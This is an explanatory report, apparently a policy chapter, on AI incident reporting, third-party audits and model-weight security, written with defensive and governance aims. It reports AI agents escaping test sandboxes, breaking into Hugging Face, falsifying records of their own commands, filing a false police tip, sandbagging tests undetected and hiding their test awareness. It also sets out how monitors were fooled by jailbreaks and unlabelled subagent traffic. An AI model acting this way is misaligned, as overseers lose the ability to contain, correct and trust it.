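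At least 131 days passed between that first application and Anthropic's public report on 9 October. A total like this is not very informative because it doesn't distinguish slow detection from slow disclosure, which are different problems. Incident reports should therefore always give the dates of the event, its discovery, the notice to government and the notice to the victim.

The existing rules are weakest on notifying victims. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require reports to the state, but neither sets a deadline for telling the affected company or person. Anthropic did notify each agency involved and brief the White House, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The key practices, which are voluntary, also include coordinating with affected parties.

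*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie reporting rules for cyber incidents to the public purposes they serve. On that reasoning, a single deadline makes little sense. A victim needs to hear within hours or days to change passwords or discard a false lead, and a two-line message is enough. A regulator trying to learn why an agent misbehaved would benefit more from a careful account a month later. Lawmakers could require the short message first, without penalising a company if some early details turn out to be wrong.

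### Investigating and fixing the cause

The agencies ask for a root-cause analysis, which looks for the underlying fault rather than the last failure. For the visa applications, the last failure was a practice form that didn't load. Two deeper causes were that the model treated this as an obstacle to get around, and that the test environment let it reach the real website. Anthropic calls the first cause "persistence" and found it behind most of the behaviours it disclosed in October.

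After the earlier intrusions, Anthropic identified two recurring faults in its model Claude. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic considered both faults more serious than the similar behaviour it had described in previous system cards.

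Anthropic also brought in METR. Their agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who may share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, although Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. According to GovAI, voluntary investigations into some of the year's other incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

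Anthropic addressed several of the causes. It shut down the automated process behind the police tip, added a validation step for future tests, and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these." This is close to practice 7, under which a company strengthens and checks its containment before letting agents resume. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks.

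Outside testing companies are a further weak point, because they often work with versions of a model that have reduced safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks such partners to commit to a set of best practices. The paper also suggests that cyber evaluations are more likely to cause trouble, because they favour persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times.

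Proving that a repair has worked takes a lot of testing. Suppose intrusions occurred in one run in 47,000 before the repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the company would have a fair chance of seeing no intrusions in its next few thousand runs. The chance of a clean record over 141,000 runs would be

(1 − 1/47,000)^141,000 ≈ 5 per cent.

So the company would need about 141,000 clean runs before it could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen at all. It would also have to assume that its monitor missed nothing and that the new runs were as tempting as the old ones. Cutting off internet access is a cruder fix than retraining the model, but far easier to verify.

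### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach but before Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, Zaheed Kara of GovAI proposed seven changes to the American state and European regimes:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
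4. require more reliable ways of attributing actions to agents;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbour arrangements that encourage candid, early reports;
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second change has the strongest support from events, since all three incidents described above occurred during tests. So did an attack on an open-source project in July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A regime that focuses on released models would have missed most of what went wrong in 2026.

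There is also a strong case for making test agents' actions easier to trace to their developers. Claude left the name and contact fields on the police form blank, and the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Even someone who had read the tip could not have connected it to an AI company. Developers could have their test agents identify themselves on every web request, or send all test traffic from published network addresses. Either measure would help a victim trace an honest mistake, though an agent trying to hide might find a way to remove the identifying information.

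Near misses are harder to report usefully because there could be so many. If a sandbox blocks 10,000 forbidden connections in a week, each might count as a near miss on a broad reading, and a regulator would learn less from 10,000 reports than from ten. A company could instead report individually any event in which only one safeguard was left between the agent and the outside world, and give totals for the rest. The totals would still help officials spot warning signs that would not appear in a list of accidents, such as attempts to leave the sandbox doubling from one model to the next even though none succeeded.

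Independent investigations are the most expensive item, so the definition of "sufficiently serious" matters a lot. A breach like the one at Hugging Face plainly warrants one, but the police tip probably doesn't, because a log, a set of instructions and a few dates are enough to explain most of it.

### Safe harbour and liability

A candid incident report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Company lawyers therefore have reason to advise against candid reporting. A safe harbour is meant to change that advice by reducing penalties for a company that reports promptly and honestly, or by barring the use of its report against it in court.

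An invented example shows how large the problem could be. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. If it reports, it expects to pay $50 million in damages. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the incident will come out anyway, in which case it would pay the same damages plus California's maximum penalty of $1 million. The expected cost of silence is

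0.2 × ($50 million + $1 million) = $10.2 million.

If the company considered only money, it would stay silent. Reporting would become the cheaper choice only if a safe harbour removed about 80 per cent of the company's liability or the state raised the penalty for concealment to $200 million.

Raising the chance of discovery is better than shielding a company from 80 per cent of its liability. Such a shield would be unfair to the victims, who would bear the cost of an accident they had no part in, and it would weaken the company's reason to prevent accidents. If the chance of discovery were 60 per cent instead of 20, the expected cost of silence would rise to $30.6 million, and the shield would need to cover only about 39 per cent of liability. Whistleblower protection, outside audits and attributable agents all raise that chance. It may already be higher than companies assume, since GovAI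 notes that independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators have all helped to reveal recent incidents.

The example leaves out reputation, which can either encourage or discourage reporting. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government, with no safe harbour and while preparing to sell shares to the public. It still drew angry statements from the police and a new federal demand. Other companies may conclude that candour would hurt them, or that the reaction would have been far worse if someone else had found the applications first.

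The most defensible safe harbour would protect the report but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff could not show a jury the company's own analysis of its mistakes, but could still obtain the logs, question the engineers and win damages. The protection would apply only if the report arrived on time and the company had not hidden or destroyed anything. It should also cover state penalties for the underlying fault, because a regulator gets information in return for forgiving a fine, while an injured person would get nothing in return for giving up damages. GovAI recommends a pilot rather than a permanent rule, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how many more reports such protection would produce.

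### Confidentiality and public learning

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a slide deck from a May workshop, distinguishes formal incident reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. An incident report contributes to that exchange only if someone shares its contents.

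Developers have good reasons to withhold some details of an incident. A description of how an agent escaped a sandbox can be used to repeat the escape until every developer with a similar sandbox has fixed the flaw. Victims may also want privacy. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that, at the request of some of those affected, Anthropic did not name the government bodies whose websites its models had used. The police and the State Department discussed their own cases publicly soon afterwards.

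California strongly favours confidentiality. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. Because the state's reporting threshold is also high, the report could be empty even for a year in which several leading developers' AI agents broke into other organisations.

Aggregated figures also omit the details that other developers need. An engineer who reads "one loss-of-control incident during evaluation" can't tell what to check. If the report adds that "the practice form failed to load, and the agent could reach the live one", the engineer knows to check whether their own test agents can reach the real website. That detail identifies no victim and gives an attacker almost no help. A workable rule would require developers to send the full report to the government immediately and publish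 a short account once they had fixed the flaw, or after 90 days at the latest. The account would give the four dates, what the agent did, which control failed and what the company changed.

Federal officials are still working out which organisation should do what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, explore new resources to help model developers prepare, and clarify how responsibility is divided among the companies that build, deploy and use a model. All three 2026 incidents described here happened inside a developer's own tests, where the question of who is responsible for what hardly arises. When a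 customer's agent causes a similar incident, the developer may have the model's transcripts, the customer may have the network logs, and each may expect the other to report it.

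## Having outsiders verify what developers report

Developers write their own safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, so a regulator needs someone outside the company to examine the evidence and confirm that these are accurate. An external auditor can check whether the company followed its framework, test what a model can do and how it behaves, or examine the controls that keep intruders out and AI agents contained. A company can pass one of these checks and fail the others, so a claim to have passed an outside audit means little unless the company says what the auditor checked.

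### What each check needs and what a pass proves

A compliance review checks only whether the company did what its framework says. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risk. xAI's 2025 standard for honesty was so lax that a model that lied 49 per cent of the time on the chosen benchmark would have passed a compliance review.

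The evidence for a compliance review comes in four tiers. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows whether it has set up the processes it promised. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff and watching them work, and technical evidence comes from reading system logs or testing the systems directly. An organisation chart can show that a safety committee exists, but the reviewer needs interviews and internal messages to find out whether the committee has ever delayed a release.

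Testers may need only the public interface to show that a model has a dangerous capability, because one success is enough. Arguing that a capability is absent requires much more access, including access to versions of the model with reduced safeguards. Testers who examine controls need access to the live systems and permission to attack them.

| | Compliance review | Model testing | Examination of controls |
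|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its framework? | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | Would the safeguards stop an intruder or a misbehaving agent? |
| Access | Internal records and staff | Public interface at least; unreleased versions for deeper tests; weights for claims about motives | Live systems and the people who run them |
| Time | Probably several weeks, once a year | Days for a fixed set of tests; months to follow a model through training | Three weeks for part of one company's monitoring |
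| What a pass proves | The company kept its promises where the auditor looked | The testers did not find the behaviour under their conditions | The attacks they tried failed on the system as it then was |

Information security already has an auditing industry. Technology companies advertise that they meet standards such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2 and usually show the audit report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has an ISO 27001 certificate. These standards are older than today's AI agents, and Homewood and colleagues rate security audit firms as weak on frontier AI. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence about ordinary information security but poor evidence that a company can contain its own models.

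### An audit plan for one promise

Many commitments are too loose to check as written, so the auditor or the company first has to turn them into controls, which are specific actions that someone either took or didn't. Suppose an imaginary developer with eight models promises, as Naver did, to test them every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. The plan, with an invented result, might look like this:

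| Step | Details |
|---|---|
| Controls | The company keeps a complete list of its models, tests each one within three months of its last test, tracks performance closely enough to notice a sixfold rise, and sends the results to a named person |
| Evidence sought | The list of models, computing records for all training jobs, dated test logs with raw outputs, performance measurements, and private interviews with the staff who ran the tests |
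| Sample | Every test of all eight models over the past year, plus 60 training jobs that the auditor picks at random from the computing records |
| Finding | The company tested seven models on time. The eighth, which only its staff use, went five months without a test while its performance rose eightfold. Staff thought the promise covered only released models |
| Remedy | The company tests the eighth model within a week and gives it no new permissions until the named person has reviewed the results. It rewrites the promise to mention internal models, and the auditor checks again after 90 days |

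The 60 training jobs are there to catch models that the company left off its list. An auditor who worked only from the list would never find them. If 5 per cent of training jobs belonged to unlisted models, the chance that a sample of 60 would miss them all is

0.95^60 ≈ 5 per cent.

The auditor should also settle how to measure performance before seeing any results, or the company could choose whichever measure rose least.

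The interviews need to be private because employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a release. Others will tell a reviewer about problems they never raised with management.

The company kept its promise for seven of eight models, so it could argue that it had largely complied. But it failed on the model that was improving fastest, which no outsider could see. The report should therefore describe the failure as well as give an overall verdict. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies decide before a review which activities they would delay if they failed in key areas. This is sensible, because a company a week from a release will find it much easier to decide that a failure is minor.

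### Assessors inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that outside assessors should be allowed to work in a developer's offices with roughly an employee's access. This lets them test the real systems, ask the engineers about anything odd, and read sensitive material on the company's own computers, so it doesn't have to leave the building.

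METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 were the first trial. METR found that the part of Anthropic's monitoring it tested covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that changing one software setting removed the label. The monitoring also missed subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. Anthropic fixed that fault within 24 hours. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when the monitors' instructions warned of the attack. According to METR, the labelling flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far that working inside a company reveals what remote testing would miss.

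The second trial shows how much outside verification depends on the terms of access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but spent six, in July and August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and these agents were often unreliable. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10 per cent of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they reviewed, those agents had used techniques for falsifying the record of their own commands.

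In October, METR published the results of a longer exercise at OpenAI. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. All three exercises covered monitoring or a past incident. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of the sandboxes and permissions that restrict a company's internal agents, although several of the escapes in 2026 began with faults in those controls.

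They recommend that assessors stay permanently, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants, because a company's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits. Assessors would have the same access as the company's own risk staff, and the company would have to explain any refusal. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings it disliked, and the assessors would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. The OpenAI investigation fell well short of this because OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

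In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting permanent assessors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman later promised employee-like access too. Krywko (2026) reports two sceptics' reactions in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who go to Friday staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends.

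Charnock et al. suggest rotating the assessors and having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. With rotation, however, each new assessor has to learn the company's systems from scratch. Capture also matters more for some findings than others. Another tester can reproduce the finding that a subagent is unmonitored, however friendly the first tester was with the engineers, but a friendship could easily influence the judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

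### What behavioural tests cannot show

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and codes increasingly presume evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not slip out of control. Behavioural tests record only what a model does, so they can't distinguish a model that conceals a hidden objective throughout testing from one that never had such an objective. This remains true however many tests an auditor runs, even if the auditor is completely independent.

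Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the tests would expose such a model 80 per cent of the time and never accuse an innocent one. After a clean result, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent.

If the model can always conceal its objective, the chance stays at 10 per cent. Behavioural tests are therefore useful evidence about models that conceal their objectives badly, but the auditor rarely knows how well a particular model does this.

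There are signs that models are getting better at adapting to who is asking without revealing it. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

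Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for many other claims, such as whether a model is biased or has a given capability. They want auditors to look inside the model as well when checking for hidden objectives and deception. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In one study they cite, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

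Those figures come from staged scenarios and would be less impressive in ordinary use. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe run on a million answers would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Auditors would also need access to the model's internals, which they seldom get. Seth and Sankarapu think secure hardware could already support such checks on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest ones. They propose a voluntary pilot and concede that a probe could give consistent results without measuring what matters for safety.

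The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is that an auditor doesn't need to determine the model's motives. Researchers in AI control design safeguards that should work even if the model is hostile. An auditor can test these by instructing a capable model to evade the monitors or escape from the sandbox, then seeing whether it succeeds. Seth and Sankarapu answer that such a test can establish a limit on the risk only while the safeguards stay in place, and that legal requirements often concern the model itself. The second point fits California's law poorly, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages the risk of a model getting around oversight, which concerns safeguards.

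Control tests also have a weakness, because they are reliable only if the attacking model tries its hardest. OpenAI found that its Astra model, when prompted, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, even by monitors built to detect this. Still, for a regulator trying to prevent harm, knowing whether the safeguards would hold is more useful than knowing the model's motives, and auditors can make progress on it now. Regulators should ask auditors to judge whether the safeguards would hold, and to report their evidence about the model's motives without drawing a conclusion.

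An audit's verdict also goes out of date, because a provider can change the weights, standing instructions, filters or software behind a public model name without changing the name. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) checked the identifying code that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers. They made 69,600 observations of six model names over two months and found that none of the names, including dated versions meant to stay fixed, reliably led to the same configuration. This doesn't prove that the models became less safe, since a new code may reflect only a change in serving software. But an outsider can't tell whether last month's audit applies to today's model. An audit report should therefore identify the exact configuration tested and list the changes that would require a new test.

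### What Illinois requires

The yearly audits under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begin in January 2028. A company that newly qualifies as a large frontier developer has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Choosing the auditor | The developer chooses |
| Payment | The developer pays, but payment may not depend on the result |
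| Conflicts of interest | Neither party may have a financial interest in the other |
| Competence | The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted; the developer may insist on reading on site and restrict notes and copies |
| Contents of the report | Whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations and the reasons for them, an assessment of internal controls, the method, the staff involved and their conflicts of interest |
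| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| Penalty for having no audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The audit is a compliance review that also assesses internal controls. If a developer's framework is vague, the auditor will have little to check the developer's conduct against. The audit covers the Illinois Act's section on frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents, which is a strange omission after the events of 2026.

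The Act's right of access is also narrow. It covers "materials" but does not expressly let auditors interview staff or test a model. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, and that "these auditors need access to people, primarily." A developer could comply with the Illinois rule by giving auditors a place to read documents and very little help understanding them.

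Officials don't automatically see the full report either. The developer sends the state a redacted copy and, even if asked for access, only has to provide a redacted version. Legislators exempted unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so they evidently expected officials to obtain some. The simplest improvement would be to let the attorney general's staff read the full report at the company's offices.

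The ban on payment by result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor who reports serious failures may still lose next year's contract. Homewood and colleagues point out that auditors want to keep large clients, and that this pressure is strongest on small firms because one client can provide much of their income. Auditors also have a reason to be thorough, since missing a failure could damage their reputation, but only if someone later discovers it. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees in the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that companies would still pay for audits but no longer choose who does them.

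### Finding enough auditors

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could carry out compliance reviews. The ratings below are their own judgements.

| Kind of firm | Knowledge of AI | Experience of compliance reviews | Handling of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accountants | Low | High | High |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Low | Medium |
| Management consultants | Low | Low | High |
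| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium |

None of them rates high on both AI and compliance expertise. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that an accounting firm lead the review and hire an evaluator as a subcontractor. This division of work is sound if the firms state in their report who checked what. Otherwise, each firm can blame the other for a failure that both missed.

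Evaluators for such a team are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit a role they don't understand. Few organisations come close to that. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to take evaluators away from testing models before release. Rules that bar auditors from joining the companies they have audited, or those companies' rivals, protect independence but make auditors harder to recruit.

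Demand for auditors will grow quickly, because six companies promised the White House they would hire them by the end of 2026 and the Illinois duty begins a year later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the law requires one. A trial would also train the auditors, who currently have no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer.

### Recognising a weak audit

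Most readers will see only a summary. An invented example of a weak one might read:

> An independent firm reviewed our safety practices this year and found that we had substantially complied with our framework. It had access to the relevant documents and made several helpful recommendations, which we are considering.

Everything in this summary could be true of the imaginary developer whose fastest-improving model went five months without a test. It omits the version of the framework the firm used, the models covered and the number of commitments checked. The phrase "relevant documents" suggests that the firm interviewed nobody and tested nothing, and the company may have decided which documents were relevant. The summary mentions recommendations without describing them or giving a deadline. The company also wrote the summary itself, so it could leave out whatever it liked.

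A better summary, by the auditor, might read:

> Between 1 March and 12 April 2028, we checked version 3 of the company's framework against its records for eight models. We tested 46 of 58 controls, interviewed 21 staff and found four failures. In the most serious, an internal model went five months without a required test. The company refused two of our requests for access, both about training methods. Its redactions do not affect our conclusions. It has agreed to correct all four failures by 30 June, and we will check that it has done so.

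A summary that admits failures or gaps makes a company look worse than one that omits them, even when both describe the same company. Admitted gaps are usually a good sign in an audit. METR and Redwood Research's account of the OpenAI investigation is more credible because it gives the share of activity missing from the transcripts and lists what they could not examine. In Illinois, readers will be able to compare the summary with the redacted report, which must describe the auditor's method and the information it reviewed. If the report lists four failures and the summary mentions none, the developer may have broken the state's ban on misleading statements about compliance.

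## Protecting model weights and development systems

An auditor can't judge a company's security without knowing whom the company is trying to keep out. Precautions that defeat an ordinary criminal may do nothing against an intelligence service with a year to prepare. But a company that tried to keep that service out of every laptop and meeting room would get little research done. Developers therefore have to decide which systems matter most and which attackers each one must withstand.

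### What attackers want

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it. The training code and research notes may stay valuable for longer, because they show how to build the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the theft of this know-how. A company can gather weights in one place and guard them, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A thief can pick some of it up from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

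*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also calls for developers to protect a model's training data and outputs. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant hidden behaviour in the model, and one who collects enough of its outputs can train an imitation. Staff accounts and test environments are less valuable in themselves, but attackers can use them to reach everything else.

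AI developers face threats from both outsiders and insiders. In 2024 OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed its staff malware that could take screenshots and copy data. OpenAI's existing controls blocked the emails, according to Fortune (2024). Email filters don't stop insiders, who already have access to company systems. In March of that year, Fortune (2024) reported that US prosecutors had charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI technology while secretly working with two companies based in China. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

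### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, introduced the security scale that most later work uses. It identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should stop.

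| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
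| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state services | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

A security level is a claim about which attackers a company can keep out, so a company can't reach one just by buying a list of products. It can also drop a level without changing its defences, because AI models are making attacks cheaper. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects these models to strengthen attackers with few resources. If a $10,000 operation can now do what used to cost $1 million, defences built to stop $10,000 operations are out of date.

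Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is working on an SL5 standard, and Thiergart and colleagues wrote the first draft. The task force wants developers to be in a position by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, though that doesn't commit either company to adopting the standard.

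Developers say little about where they stand on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that nobody had publicly stated the companies' levels. The closest substitute is a company's description of the attackers it aims to stop. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the stricter security it had adopted for Claude Opus 4 should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not claim protection against sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. This roughly matches SL3, except that SL3 also covers some of the insiders Anthropic excluded.

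Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale to recommend a security level for each dangerous capability, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are more precise than Anthropic's description, but they are targets for future models and don't show how well Google protects its current ones.

### Restricting access

Most researchers need a model's answers but not a copy of its weights. The SL5 draft therefore puts the weights in "weight enclaves", small networks inside a larger one that has no connection to the internet. Staff and AI agents in the larger network can send requests to the model. Only programs that need the weights, such as training programs, run inside an enclave, and only after someone has tested and cryptographically signed their code. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave.

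This would be a big change for companies whose researchers are used to trying things out. The FAR.AI speaker said some weights were on researchers' own laptops. The draft allows for some speed by letting AI models run experiments in confined environments outside the enclave, where unreviewed code can't reach the weights directly.

Sensitive operations on the weights also require two people's approval. Suppose 1 in 200 of the people with access would help a thief. If the company chose two of them at random, the chance that both would help is

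(1/200)² = 1 in 40,000.

The protection is much weaker if the two can choose each other, so companies should rotate the people who give approval.

### How long a copy takes

Weights are large files, which gives the defender an advantage. A company can install hardware that limits how fast data leaves the enclave, and an intruder who controls the software can't raise the limit. For a model of one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, the time to copy it is

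time = size / rate.

Copying 1 terabyte of model weights at 1 megabyte per second takes 10^12 / 10^6 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes 10,000 seconds, or just under 3 hours. The slower limit gives the security team more than a week to notice the theft and stop it.

The thief may not need the whole terabyte. Storing each weight with a quarter as many bits usually makes a model somewhat worse but still useful, and it would cut the copying time at the slower rate to 2.9 days. If the enclave has four exits, each with the same limit, the thief can use them all and finish in about 17 hours. The company therefore has to limit the total rate across all exits and base that limit on the size of the smallest useful copy.

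A strict limit also restricts legitimate use. If 100,000 customers each receive 50 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes per token, the model sends out

100,000 × 50 × 4 = 20 megabytes per second.

A thief who could use a channel of that size would need only about 14 hours to copy the full terabyte. To make the theft take a year, the company would have to limit total traffic to about 32 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 160 conversations at once. A hard limit therefore suits a model that a company keeps for its own research much better than it suits a popular chatbot.

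Thiergart and colleagues mainly have the first kind of model in mind, and concede that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They suggest saving capacity by summarising results inside the enclave and removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. The company also has to watch for weights hidden in ordinary-looking output. The limit has to be combined with physical security because these measures don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

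Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, and any transfer above the limit has to use encrypted drives. Training one model across several data centres might therefore be impossible or require very different methods. The task force lists this as an open question.

### Chips

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. The SL5 draft calls for decryption only inside the AI chip, which would block access by the computer it is plugged into. Before receiving any weights, the chip would also have to prove its identity and show that it is running authorised software. An intruder who took over the surrounding computer would find only encrypted data.

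Companies can't yet buy all the hardware protections they need for model weights. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial chip makers' security assumptions exclude physical attacks. Existing designs also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to carry out a theft. New hardware features take years to develop, so a developer that waits for an emergency to request them will be too late.

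### Vetting and watching staff

The draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the lowest tier go through baseline checks, while investigators interview those in the top two and their referees. Only top-tier staff may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. The company monitors top-tier staff more closely than others and restricts what work they can do after they leave.

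A company vetting its staff lacks a government's legal powers to question people and search records, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help. Close monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong. It is easier to justify for a few dozen people who handle the weights than for a whole workforce, which is another reason to limit access to few people.

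### Isolating test environments

A test environment has to contain the AI agent as well as keep intruders out. In summer 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI escaped their test environments in different ways, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Anthropic's models reached the internet through a path that someone had left open by mistake, and treated what they found there as part of the exercise. OpenAI's models broke out through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and a second unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face.

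Checking the network settings would have closed Anthropic's open path. OpenAI needed more than one barrier because nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. The federal guidance of October 2026 recommends separate protections for the software that gives a model its tools, the computer it runs on and the wider network. According to Johnson, it also recommends that testers search for ways agents might leave notes for one another or communicate in secret.

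Dangerous material can enter a development system too. A web page or code library may contain hidden instructions for the models that read it, or examples designed to corrupt training. The SL5 draft would hold all outside data in a separate area until automated screening had cleared it, and people would review anything the screening flagged. Thiergart and colleagues admit that today's screening would not stop a sophisticated attacker.

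### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. OpenAI estimated that this happened about two days before the discovery. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations.

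ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports the main allegations in the criminal complaint. Security footage showed the engineer near the room about six times in September, though he had no authority to enter it. After the device was found, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which recorded him going in and checking behind the television. He also left a bag containing his wallet, identification and another recorder elsewhere in the building.

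OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. His defence asked the public to withhold judgment, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

If the allegations are true, the target was the know-how that RAND describes, and a limit on outgoing data would have made no difference. Someone could learn which training method had worked by overhearing one meeting. The SL5 draft bans microphones and wireless devices from its most sensitive areas, which would help only if executives held such conversations there, and would cost much more than locking a door and installing a camera earlier.

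### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

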